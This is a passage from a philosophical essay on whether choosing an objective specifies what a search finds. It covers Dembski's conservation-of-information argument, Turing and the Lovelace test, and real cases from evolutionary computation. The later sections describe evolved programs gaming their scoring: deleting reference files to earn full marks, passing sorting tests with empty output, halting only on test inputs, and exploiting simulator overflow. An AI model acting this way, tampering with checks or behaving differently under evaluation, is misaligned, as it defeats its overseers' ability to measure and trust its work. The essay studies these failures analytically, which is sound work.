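The algebra is sound, but the result depends on the average success of the searches in the pool. In the 2006 paper, Dembski assumes, without deriving it, that this average is no better than blind search. If the average were 1/16 instead, up to a quarter of the searches could reach 1/4, and finding one might take only 2 bits. The dispatcher who wants a short route for her van picks from a handful of textbook methods that have worked on similar problems, not from all conceivable procedures, most of which would ignore the lengths or misuse them.

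Dembski would ask how the textbooks came to contain good methods. That is a fair question, but the theorem applies to it only if the pool the textbooks came from was no better than blind search on average, and each further step back requires the same assumption.

In *Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2022) denies that his results depend on uniform probabilities. The theorem he considers most important, published with Marks and the computer scientist Winston Ewert in 2013, allows any baseline that gives the target at least as much probability as uniform sampling does. One can therefore measure how much a search improves on a method already in use, but the theorem does not establish which baseline describes how people, or nature, obtain their searches.

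### From the theorem to a designer

Dembski's use of this mathematics has changed since his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). In Häggström's reconstruction, the book argued that blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal, and that by the no-free-lunch theorem no other algorithm could be expected to do better unless someone had fitted the algorithm and the fitness function one to the other. Evolution would then leave that fit to be explained, and Dembski held that all the evidence pointed to intelligence as its source.

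He writes in the 2022 article that conservation of information began as a "forensic tool" for finding where programmers had slipped information into their simulations. Around 2007 he and Marks began proving theorems about it. He now distinguishes these from the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare searches across many problems. In his own theorems, he grants that some searches do better than others on a particular problem, then asks what makes the difference.

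In 2025 Dembski published a monograph, *The Law of Conservation of Information*, in the journal *BIO-Complexity*. In his summary of it, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares this law to the second law of thermodynamics, because both forbid things and neither explains how anything gets built. The monograph opens with premise 3 in its plainest form. Dembski writes that the information search algorithms output "always needed first to be programmed into them", a passage Roy quotes in order to reject it in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum.

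The theorem does not support so strong a statement. In 2006 Dembski listed two ways to end the regress. Either an act of intelligence created the information, or the information is "the unintelligent (mechanical) outworking of preexisting information". In 2022 he gave a similar pair of readings, but rejected the one on which the information was there from the beginning. He based this on a passage by the philosopher Holmes Rolston about the origin of genetic information, not on the theorem, which is compatible with both readings. If the information was there from the beginning, the people who designed the search may never have known it, though it could still have an intelligent source of another kind. *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Dembski, Evolution News & Views, 2012) suggests that one can view the laws and constants of physics as the solution to a search for a universe that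 permits life. But even if the universe has a designer, that would not show that the dispatcher supplied the information in her van's route.

Dembski also needs a separate premise to stop the regress at intelligence. A good search is rare whether an engineer or a computer finds it, so the inequality applies equally to both. In the 2006 paper, he relies on Douglas Robertson's view that the ability to create information is the defining feature of intelligence, then immediately asks where the intelligence came from.

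Dembski applies the same premise to artificial intelligence. In the podcast interview *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (Intelligent Design the Future, 2026), he maintains that a search never gives out more information than went in. He accepts that people can delegate decisions to a machine, but regards it as a further question whether a conscious mind with its own purposes lies behind those decisions. Marks makes the stronger claim that programs cannot be creative. In his book *Non-Computable You* (2022), he defends it with the Lovelace test, which a program passes only if its designers cannot explain what it produced. Neither position follows from the p/q inequality, which does not distinguish between conscious and unconscious searchers.

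### Regularities that nobody arranged

Häggström's objection to the 2002 argument is that real fitness functions look nothing like random ones. With a random function, changing one letter of a healthy animal's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, and the result would almost certainly not live. But people are born with new mutations all the time and are mostly fine. Häggström calls this tendency of similar candidates to have similar scores *clustering*. It is close to what McDermott calls locality, and it makes moving to a better neighbour worthwhile because even better candidates may be nearby.

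Dembski had hinted that a function so well suited to search must itself need a designer. Häggström replies that clustering is another example of similar causes having similar effects, which is true nearly everywhere in science. In the preprint of his article, he credits the central argument to Richard Wein, who made it in 2002 in the TalkOrigins Archive's *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*.

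Clustering can supply active information even if nobody knows the answer. If a heater is under one of 1,024 floor tiles in a row, an engineer who does not know which one can measure the temperature of two neighbouring tiles in the middle. Heat weakens with distance, so the warmer tile is on the heater's side, and she can rule out the other half of the row. Ten such comparisons, which take at most twenty measurements, leave one tile. Checking twenty different tiles at random would find the heater with a probability of 20/1024, or about 2%, so her method has about 5.7 bits of active information.

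In Dembski's favourite illustration, which is very similar, someone hunting for an Easter egg in a huge field has almost no chance until a helper who knows where it is calls out "warmer" or "colder". The engineer gets equally good guidance from a thermometer, although nobody knows where the heater is until she finishes. She supplied a method that suits the way heat spreads. But the same method would have worked for any of the 1,024 tiles, so it cannot contain the heater's position, which came from the measurements.

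The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse similarly argues that natural selection carries information from the environment into genomes. Dembski calls this an article of faith and demands to know where in the environment the information is and how it is structured. Whatever the answer in biology, in the engineer's case the information is in the temperatures, which fall off on both sides of the heater.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English used the argument from physics against Dembski, Ewert and Marks in 2015. Felsenstein argued that forces weaken with distance, so most parts of an organism affect each other very little, which makes fitness functions much smoother than random ones. A participant in Roy's thread, evidently Felsenstein, gives the example of a chemical reaction in his earwax, which has little effect on the proteins in his toenails. A mutation that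 alters the reaction will usually not affect the proteins.

Ewert granted part of this, replying that weak long-range interactions should make the landscape "somewhat smoother than random chance" and so be "a source of some active information". *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument*, a post on the Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, quotes the passage and declares the dispute finished. That was premature for biology, because Ewert did not think smoothness from physics would be enough to account for living things. He admitted that he had no proof of this, but added that Felsenstein had not demonstrated the opposite either. His evidence was that the smoothness in the computer models he had studied came from their builders' purposes.

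We can judge premise 3 without settling how much smoothness biology needs, because if physics is the source of any active information, designers are not always the source. Ewert's remark about models has some force, though. Nothing in a computer becomes smooth just because forces outside it weaken with distance. A programmer writes the scoring rule, and if similar candidates get similar scores, it is because of something she wrote or copied in.

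According to the participant in Roy's thread, Dembski answers the argument in his 2025 monograph by listing physical processes that are not smooth, as if Felsenstein had claimed that every fitness function was smooth. Felsenstein needs only the weaker claim that many are much smoother than random noise. Dembski's better reply is to ask why physics makes them so. Another participant remarks that this would turn conservation of information into an argument about the fine-tuning of the universe, with no special bearing on evolution. The argument would have no special bearing on computer searches either.

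Dembski cites English as a forerunner. In a 1996 paper, which Evolution News & Views quotes, English wrote that what an optimiser learns about unobserved values is "ultimately due to its prior information of value distributions", and he spoke of conservation of information. By 2015 he had become one of the critics, and he and Felsenstein argued that a realistic model would not have a random landscape. One can accept the mathematics in the 1996 paper and still reject the wording. A search that suits its problem behaves *as if* it had prior information about the scores, but the fit may be due to a fact about the world that the search does not contain.

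Wolpert, whose theorem Dembski had borrowed, reviewed *No Free Lunch* in 2002 and complained that its treatment of the theorems was "written in jello", too loose to check. He also seems to have been the source of the objection that the theorem does not cover species that evolve in response to each other. Häggström thinks this objection misses the main fault, because one could devise a similar theorem for such species and it would be just as irrelevant, since real landscapes are not random. The objection also has little bearing on fixed objectives, because when species evolve in response to each other, a candidate's score changes with its rivals.

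Even a search with no regularity to exploit can succeed if the target is large enough. PvM (2006), in *Intelligent Design Explained*, presents an analysis by Erik Tellgren, who argues that on the rugged landscapes implied by the no-free-lunch theorem, evolution's absolute performance is "not prohibitively bad". Häggström finds it hard to see how evolution could work on such a landscape. The two may have targets of different sizes in mind. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough, 500 blind tries have a 99.3% chance of finding one without anyone supplying active information. Dembski's argument always assumes a tiny target, and if only one candidate in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ will do, no realistic number of blind tries would help.

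### Programs that contain the answer

Premise 3 is true of some searches. In the 1980s Richard Dawkins wrote a program that starts from random letters and produces the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" by repeatedly copying the text with errors and keeping the copy that best matches the line. The line has 28 places with 27 possible characters in each, so the endogenous information for a blind search is about 133 bits. Dembski asks how Dawkins found a fitness function that leads to this phrase when most lead nowhere near it, and the answer is that Dawkins typed the phrase into the program.

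Dembski and his colleagues treat this as the typical case, but their critics disagree. In *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), Marks, Dembski and Ewert examine, among others, programs for the Steiner tree problem, which is to join a set of points with the shortest network of lines, adding extra junctions where they help. A participant in Roy's thread says that the three found places where someone had tuned the code to work better, and mistook this tuning for hidden information about the solution. But the tuning is the same for every set of points, whereas a program that contained the answer would need a different one for each set, because the best network differs.

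Roy adds that Sal Cordova, an opponent of evolution, insisted that one such program was only repeating what its author had put in. Yet Cordova could not work out the program's solution when he had the code. Roy asks how a programmer can put in something she does not know. He also asks why these programs do not always return the same answer, but this question is less telling, because they use random numbers and would return the same answer if given the same ones.

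Tuning raises the chance of success over many sets of points, so it contributes active information as Dembski and Marks define it. The tuning contains no solutions, but it still counts because their definition covers knowledge of the kind of problem as well as knowledge of its answer.

The Dutch mathematician Ronald Meester rejects intelligent design but argues for part of Dembski's conclusion. In *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems*, Meester (2009) agrees with Häggström that the theorem does not apply to living things, but argues that a computer search can reach a very special target only if the programmer tailored the algorithm to the scoring rule, with "insight into the future". His example is a search for the word YES among all three-letter strings. A string gets 1 point if its first letter is right, 2 for the second and 4 for the third, so a score of 5 means that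 only the middle letter is wrong. The algorithm keeps the letters that are right and changes the others.

If it never tries the same letter twice in the same place, this algorithm needs at most 26 tries, whereas blind search needs nearly 8,800 on average. But it finds any of the 17,576 possible strings equally fast if someone changes the scoring rule to match. The programmer tailored the algorithm to a system of points, and only the scoring rule contains the word YES. Meester also accepts that a programmer cannot foresee the route to a special target or everything the search finds on the way. He notes that a programmer who wanted only a score of 6 and had BES in mind might find YES instead. So his argument shows that people arrange for searches to succeed, but not that they supply what the searches find.

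Programmers also contribute less obviously, through what the 2017 book calls "back room tuning". A programmer may run a search, dislike the result, change a setting and repeat until it works. If she picks the best of 256 versions, her choice can supply up to 8 bits of information. She gets those bits from watching how each version performs on the problem rather than from insight, much as the engineer learns from her thermometer.

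### Where the van's route came from

The dispatcher's search has to pick out one pair of routes, the shortest and its reverse, from 1,814,400 such pairs, which takes about 20.8 bits of information. She or the programmer deliberately encoded some of the information the program uses. The dispatcher wanted short routes, so she scored routes by distance. The programmer chose the swapping rule because she knew it suits road maps.

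The dispatcher supplied other information without knowing what it implied. She loaded a map with 45 distances between pairs of towns, which determine the shortest route. If she loads the map of another district, the same program returns a different route, so the difference between the routes comes from the maps. The map also wrongly listed the ford as a road. Neither she nor the surveyor who recorded the ford had any route in mind. A physics simulator can also supply information that nobody has examined, because its equations have consequences that its developers never worked out, and so can a large data set that nobody has read.

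This is close to an older sense of "conservation of information", the phrase Dembski took up. The biologist Peter Medawar used it in the 1980s for a law under which, according to Evolution News & Views, a system that derives consequences from axioms adds nothing that was not already implicit in them. The map and the scoring rule imply the shortest route in the same way that axioms imply a theorem. The route is therefore "specified" in the sense of being entailed, but a person can supply axioms and go for years without any idea of a theorem they imply.

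Finally, the search relies on regularities that the programmer may have noticed but did not create. Roads stay where they are while the program runs, and two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths.

In a search that runs entirely inside a computer, premise 3 is true in the sense that people wrote or loaded everything the program uses. It is false even in that sense once the search takes measurements from outside. If the dispatcher had her van try a different order every day and timed each trip, the information used to pick the fastest order would come from the roads, not from a file. And if "supply" implies that the designers knew what they were supplying, premise 3 holds for Dawkins's program but for few searches that anyone runs to solve a problem. The argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the dispatcher specified the trip through the ford only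 if choosing a scoring rule and loading a map she had not checked amounts to specifying whatever follows from them.

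## Whether choosing an objective specifies the behaviour that satisfies it

Premise 4 of the no-free-lunch argument is that people who supply the information a search uses have thereby specified whatever it finds. We can test this premise alone by granting premise 3 in full. Suppose the dispatcher wrote the routing program herself and measured every road during one dry August, so everything in the computer came from her. In January, the program sends the van through the ford. If premise 4 is true, she specified that trip.

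The programmer specified the route in the sense that her program, her map and the random numbers together entail it. But any deterministic program and its inputs entail its output, even if the program is broken. If she had typed a minus sign by mistake and the program had returned the longest route, that route would have been entailed too. Entailment is therefore no evidence that she controls the result. To control it, she would have to choose the inputs because of the route they lead to, which she can only do if she knows what that route is.

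If "specified" means foreseen or intended, the argument also needs the premise that designers know what their choices entail, which its four premises do not supply. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. People can also want something without wanting everything that comes with it. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. Similarly, the dispatcher can want the shortest route without wanting to cross the ford.

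The extra premise would not quite establish intention, since a designer may know about a consequence and merely tolerate it. But she would at least have had the chance to change the objective first.

### A vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. In an earlier edition, the robot brings in a load of dirt each morning instead. A footnote in that edition suggests that a designer might settle for such a measure because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

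In a small version, the floor holds three units of dirt and the robot has ten steps. In each step it tries either to pick up one unit or to dump one from its bag, and it earns 1 point for every unit it picks up. Trying to pick up from a clean floor, or to dump from an empty bag, wastes the step.

The designer expects the robot to pick up the three units and earn 3 points. But it can earn 6 points in nine steps by picking up all three, dumping them and picking them up again. No plan earns more, because the robot can pick up at most three units more than it dumps. Seven pick-ups would therefore require at least four dumps, or eleven steps in total.

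With two choices at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Only eight of them clean the floor without ever putting dirt back, which earns 3 points. Of all the plans, 820, or four in five, earn more than that, and 135 earn the maximum of 6 points. Blind search takes (N + 1)/(T + 1) draws on average to find one of T target plans among N, so it would find one of the 135 best plans after about 7.5 draws and one of the eight that never put dirt back after about 114.

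So even blind search soon returns behaviour that nobody wanted. It has no active information, so the designer cannot have specified the dumping by helping the search. She contributed only the scoring rule, which she chose because she believed it would reward cleaning.

The no-free-lunch theorem limits how fast a search can find high-scoring plans on average. It takes each plan's score as given, so it does not determine which plans score highly.

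Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward what they want in the environment, which here is a clean floor, instead of how they think the robot should behave. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step that ends with a clean floor. The ranking then reverses:

| Plan | Score for dirt picked up | Score for a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Try to pick up ten times | 3 | 8 |
| Pick up three, dump three, try to pick up four times | 6 | 3 |
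| Pick up one and dump it, four times over, then pick up two | 6 | 0 |

The last plan gets the top score under the first measure even though the floor is never clean. Under the second measure, only one of the 1,024 plans earns 8 points, and it is the one the designer had in mind. She has now specified the behaviour in all three senses, but only because the example is small enough for her to work out which plan scores highest.

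A designer who scores a cleaning robot only on average cleanliness leaves open how it should work. Russell and Norvig point out that a robot that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks.

Designers could specify a robot's behaviour more directly than by choosing an objective if they wrote a table that gives an action for every possible sequence of percepts (what the robot senses at each moment). Russell and Norvig explain that such a table describes more or less everything the robot does. In their simplest example, the robot perceives which of two squares it is on and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible percepts. A table for ten steps could need as many as 1,398,100 rows. Designers write an objective largely to avoid filling in such a table.

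### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered two variants of Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," largely because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

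This alone is weak evidence, because a more careful engineer would have been surprised less often. Turing's stronger argument is that his opponents assumed that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He called this assumption useful in many circumstances but false. It also leads people to see no value in merely working out consequences from data and general principles.

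Premise 4 depends on the same assumption. If the dispatcher immediately saw everything that followed from the 45 distances she typed in, typing them in would amount to choosing the route.

Other early researchers in artificial intelligence gave a similar reply to the complaint that programs do only what programmers tell them. They argued that writing general instructions does not enable a programmer to grasp their remote consequences. The vacuum cleaner's designer was thinking of the dirt already on the floor when she wrote "1 point per unit", but the rule applies equally to dirt from the robot's own bag.

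Turing also described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. He was arguing against people who conclude that humans cannot be machines because no rules for human behaviour are known, but the example also shows that even a small program can be hard to predict from its outputs.

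A program's designer has an advantage over that observer because she can read the code. Turing could have worked out any of his program's replies with pencil and paper, but that would have meant carrying out the program's steps himself. This raises the question of whether reading a program is ever a quicker way to learn its output than running it.

### Running a program to learn its output

Choosing an objective sometimes specifies the behaviour that satisfies it. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one needs a million additions, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once.

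No method can correctly predict every program's output sooner than the program itself would produce it. Suppose a predictor could do this. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs something different from the prediction. The predictor would finish first, because the program has to run it before producing any output, but the prediction would be wrong.

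Some programs have shortcuts, like the formula for the sum, but the argument rules out a shortcut that works for every program. So for a program with no known shortcut, the only general way to learn the output is to run it or do equivalent work.

The halting problem is the limiting case. No method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936. The proof constructs a program that runs the supposed method on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will loop. Running a program is not a complete method either, because one that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

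Strictly, the result concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real computers are finite, as Russell and Norvig point out in *Philosophical Foundations*, another chapter of the textbook. A computer with k bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵏ internal states. If it runs for more than 2ᵏ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. It is therefore possible in principle to determine whether it stops, but with only 1,000 bits this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps. Similarly, Russell and Norvig note that one could find the best program for a machine by testing all 2ᵏ of them, but that this might not be feasible when k is large.

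The dispatcher cares about how hard it would be to work out the result without running the search. She need not worry about whether the search will halt, since most searches stop after a set number of trials.

She can still know some things about the route in advance. It will visit every town exactly once, because she wrote the program so that every candidate does. It will also be no longer than the route the search started from, if the program keeps the best order it has found. It is reasonable to say that she specified those features, in all three senses, but not the ford. Under Premise 4, the behaviour is a single item that designers either specify or don't, but they usually specify part of it.

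People can be to blame for things they did not specify. Perhaps she ought to have checked the map for fords, and perhaps she should pay for the damaged parcels. A farmer who leaves a gate open may likewise be responsible for the damage his cows do, even though he did not choose which garden they would trample.

### The Lovelace test

Defenders of premise 4 can grant that programs surprise their designers and deny that this matters. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. They complained that the Turing test encourages trickery, and that the builders of such systems know very well that they have only tried to fool people. Their replacement depends on what the builder can explain. Franceschelli and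 Musolesi (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, give its conditions in full. A system A, designed by a human H, passes if and only if

1. A produces an output o;
2. o comes from processes that A can repeat, and is not a fluke hardware error;
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

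The vacuum cleaner does not meet the third condition. Its designer may be astonished to see it dump the dirt, but she can soon explain why it does. The robot earns a point for every unit it picks up, and dumping a unit lets it pick that unit up again. The dispatcher can likewise explain the ford by looking at her map.

Robert Marks, who holds that programs cannot be creative, uses this test to discount surprise as evidence of creativity. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article based on his podcast discussion of the test with Selmer Bringsjord, is subtitled "Surprising results do not equate to creativity". Introducing another part of the discussion, Mind Matters (2020) reports that many people think the Turing test works poorly, especially for judging creativity. Turing's reply to Lovelace also has a gap, because she wrote about originating things and his most direct answer was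 to a claim about surprise.

The test suggests a defence of premise 4. If the designers can trace an output to the architecture, data and basic functions they built in, then the machine added nothing of its own, and the output is theirs even if it surprised them. This is close to Samuel's view that a machine's apparent intentions derive from its programmer's intentions, through rules the programmer supplied.

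Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, also explain its output. On this view, even systems that learn must fail, because one can deduce the data they needed to produce the output.

*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues instead that when experts label the training examples, the power lies with those experts, whereas generative models learn without such labels and so come closer to passing. It adds that a system must also be able to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the output as its own. *Creative Data Generation* (2023) notes that even people who clearly understand a machine's design may not fully understand what happens inside it during training.

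Much of this disagreement is about what "explain" means. If pointing to the algorithm and the data is enough, designers can explain any repeatable output, because the program and its inputs entail it. If an explanation has to show a person why this output appeared instead of another, some large neural networks may already pass the test, because their developers often cannot give one. But a machine could then count as creative because it is hard to understand, and stop counting as creative once someone published a good analysis of it. *Creative Data Generation* describes a related paradox, in which an output looks less creative once people know the steps that led to it.

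### Explaining an output and specifying it

Even if designers can always explain an output afterwards, they may not have specified it. An explanation works back from an existing output to its causes. To specify an output in the foreseen or intended sense, designers must have it in mind when they make their choices. Investigators can often explain why a bridge collapsed from the drawings, the loads and the weather, but nobody concludes that the engineer specified the collapse, even though she chose all the faulty dimensions.

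Explaining can also be far easier than predicting. Once someone has the dumping plan, they can check that it earns 6 points in only ten steps of arithmetic. But to know beforehand that a plan like this would win, the designer would have had to think of it or search for it. If she can explain the dumping only after the run, then she learned something about her own scoring rule from the run.

Marks could correctly answer that she learned only what the rule already implied, but this shows only that the behaviour was specified in the sense that the rule entails it.

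Marks and Bringsjord can still maintain a thesis about creativity, that a program deserves no credit for originating an output its makers can account for. They may be right, but this supports premise 4 only if designers must have specified whatever their machine does not originate. Many outcomes are neither originated nor specified. When an engineer opens a sluice, the water runs downhill along a path she did not choose, and nobody credits the water with originating that path. The vacuum cleaner's dumping could likewise be an unwanted consequence of the scoring rule that shows no creativity in the robot.

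Later tests in the same tradition do not depend on what the designer knows. In Riedl's version, a person sets a creative task with as many constraints as she likes and judges whether the result meets them. His example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee makes sure that the task is realistic for an average human. Neither the judge nor the referee needs to know how the system works.

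In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell AI-generated images from human art and to rate some of each. They did no better than chance under certain conditions, and rated the AI-generated images about as highly as the human ones. These results concern how people respond to a machine's work, and would be the same whether its designers had foreseen every image or none.

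Franceschelli and Musolesi quote the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that whether computers could ever really be creative is partly a question about meaning and partly "a disguised request for a moral political decision". Whether a designer knew what her objective would reward is a more ordinary question, and the answer can differ between programs.

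## Unplanned solutions in evolutionary computation

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is a hypothetical textbook example, but researchers who run evolutionary algorithms have seen plenty of real cases. For a long time, they mostly shared these with each other over lunch or in talks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers.

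The collection has four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. In the second, high-scoring candidates relied on faults in the software or hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble living things.

### Fitness functions that rewarded something else

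In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A tall body starts the trial with potential energy, and toppling turns this into speed. Some even somersaulted to keep moving. The problem was obvious to anyone who watched the simulation, and Sims solved it by letting each body settle before he started measuring.

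GenProg repairs programs by evolving their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests that the repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

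In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers read the winning programs and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files. With nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. The objective, which the researchers had assumed was fixed, depended on files that a candidate could delete.

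Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. His programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain computations, and he wanted to prevent this so that he could study robustness to mutation separately. He paused the system at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

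Ofria found that he had been feeding the same inputs to every mutant in the test environment. The surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but the programs didn't need any concept of a test to do it. Ofria's filter deleted fast mutants unless they happened to be slow on the test inputs, so programs that were slow only on those inputs accumulated over time.

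When Ofria varied the inputs, programs appeared that did the useful computation at random, for example half the time, which gave them an even chance of passing the test. The descendants of those that passed could then copy themselves faster in the main environment. He finally solved this by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting, as the system ran, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Unlike Sims, Ofria had not written an objective for his programs to maximise. They competed to copy themselves, and his rule only decided which mutants to remove.

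### Faults, elbows and a useless fin

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. It had to brake the aircraft without putting too much stress on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. It stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. The winning software applied a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded none. Feldt's experience led to work on using evolutionary search to find bugs deliberately.

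Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. Each gait was classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination of these shares. It found a gait even for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

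Peter Krcah's simulated swimmers sometimes had small body parts that seemed carefully placed but did nothing obvious. One creature had what looked like a fin on its back. Krcah traced its ancestry and found that the fin began as a large block that an early mutation added at random. The block later got in the way of swimming, but his mutation rule could only shrink and move body parts, not delete them. Later mutations therefore reduced the block to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did least harm. The fin resembles a vestigial organ, so the story belongs to the fourth group. The creature had a fin because of how the search algorithm made changes, not because the objective favoured one.

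Search algorithms also tend to return whatever kind of solution is most common among the candidates. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design does this by connecting each light sensor to the opposite wheel, but many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, and only a tiny share produce the well-known design, which needs a delicate balance. The experimenters were pleased with the spinning robots because they also coped better with high speeds and differences in hardware.

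### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In these cases people had written the simulator, or at least the scoring rule. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, relied more on physical hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. He used a ten-by-ten block of cells in one corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and where its signals went, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10⁵⁴².

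The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, and the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task could not be done.

He loaded every candidate onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. The score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. None of the first fifty circuits showed any ability to do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error. The whole run took two to three weeks.

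To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path of wires or cells leading to the output. One such cell's output was connected to nothing, yet when he held the cell constant, the circuit worked much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant each cell to handle only 0s and 1s. But a cell is a small group of transistors that can take any voltage in between, and the score depended only on the voltage at the output pin, not on how the circuit produced it.

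Thompson put a good deal of information into the score. In earlier experiments, which failed, he had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Averaging the voltage instead gave credit for small improvements. He also adjusted the score so that a circuit that only copied its input would earn nothing, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. Both choices drew on knowledge of how to search for a tone discriminator, but neither specified that unconnected cells should influence each other.

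### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kHz and without capacitors. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain how he went about it. He built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in many different ways, and measured each circuit's output twenty times over two milliseconds. For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

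a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the twenty readings, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency and the last bracket rewards the right one. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell had left it out at first, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve on.

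Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were picking up and amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial. To receive such weak signals, a circuit also needs an input that draws almost no current, which an open switch on the board provided. If someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

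Some of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while he was measuring them, because they used the oscilloscope as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

### Sorting the cases

None of the experimenters foresaw their results, but every result followed from the combination of the objective, the search algorithm and the environment. In Ofria's case, the rule for removing mutants took the place of the objective. The cases differ in whether anyone wanted the result and in what the experimenters had overlooked.

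| Case | Did the experimenters want it? | What they had overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling bodies | No | A tall body starts with energy |
| GenProg's empty list | No | An empty list counts as sorted |
| Ofria's programs that halt in tests | No | The test inputs never changed |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | No | Very large forces register as zero |
| Cully's elbow-walking robot | Yes | The robot can walk on its back |
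| Krcah's fin | No, though it did little harm | Mutation could not delete body parts |
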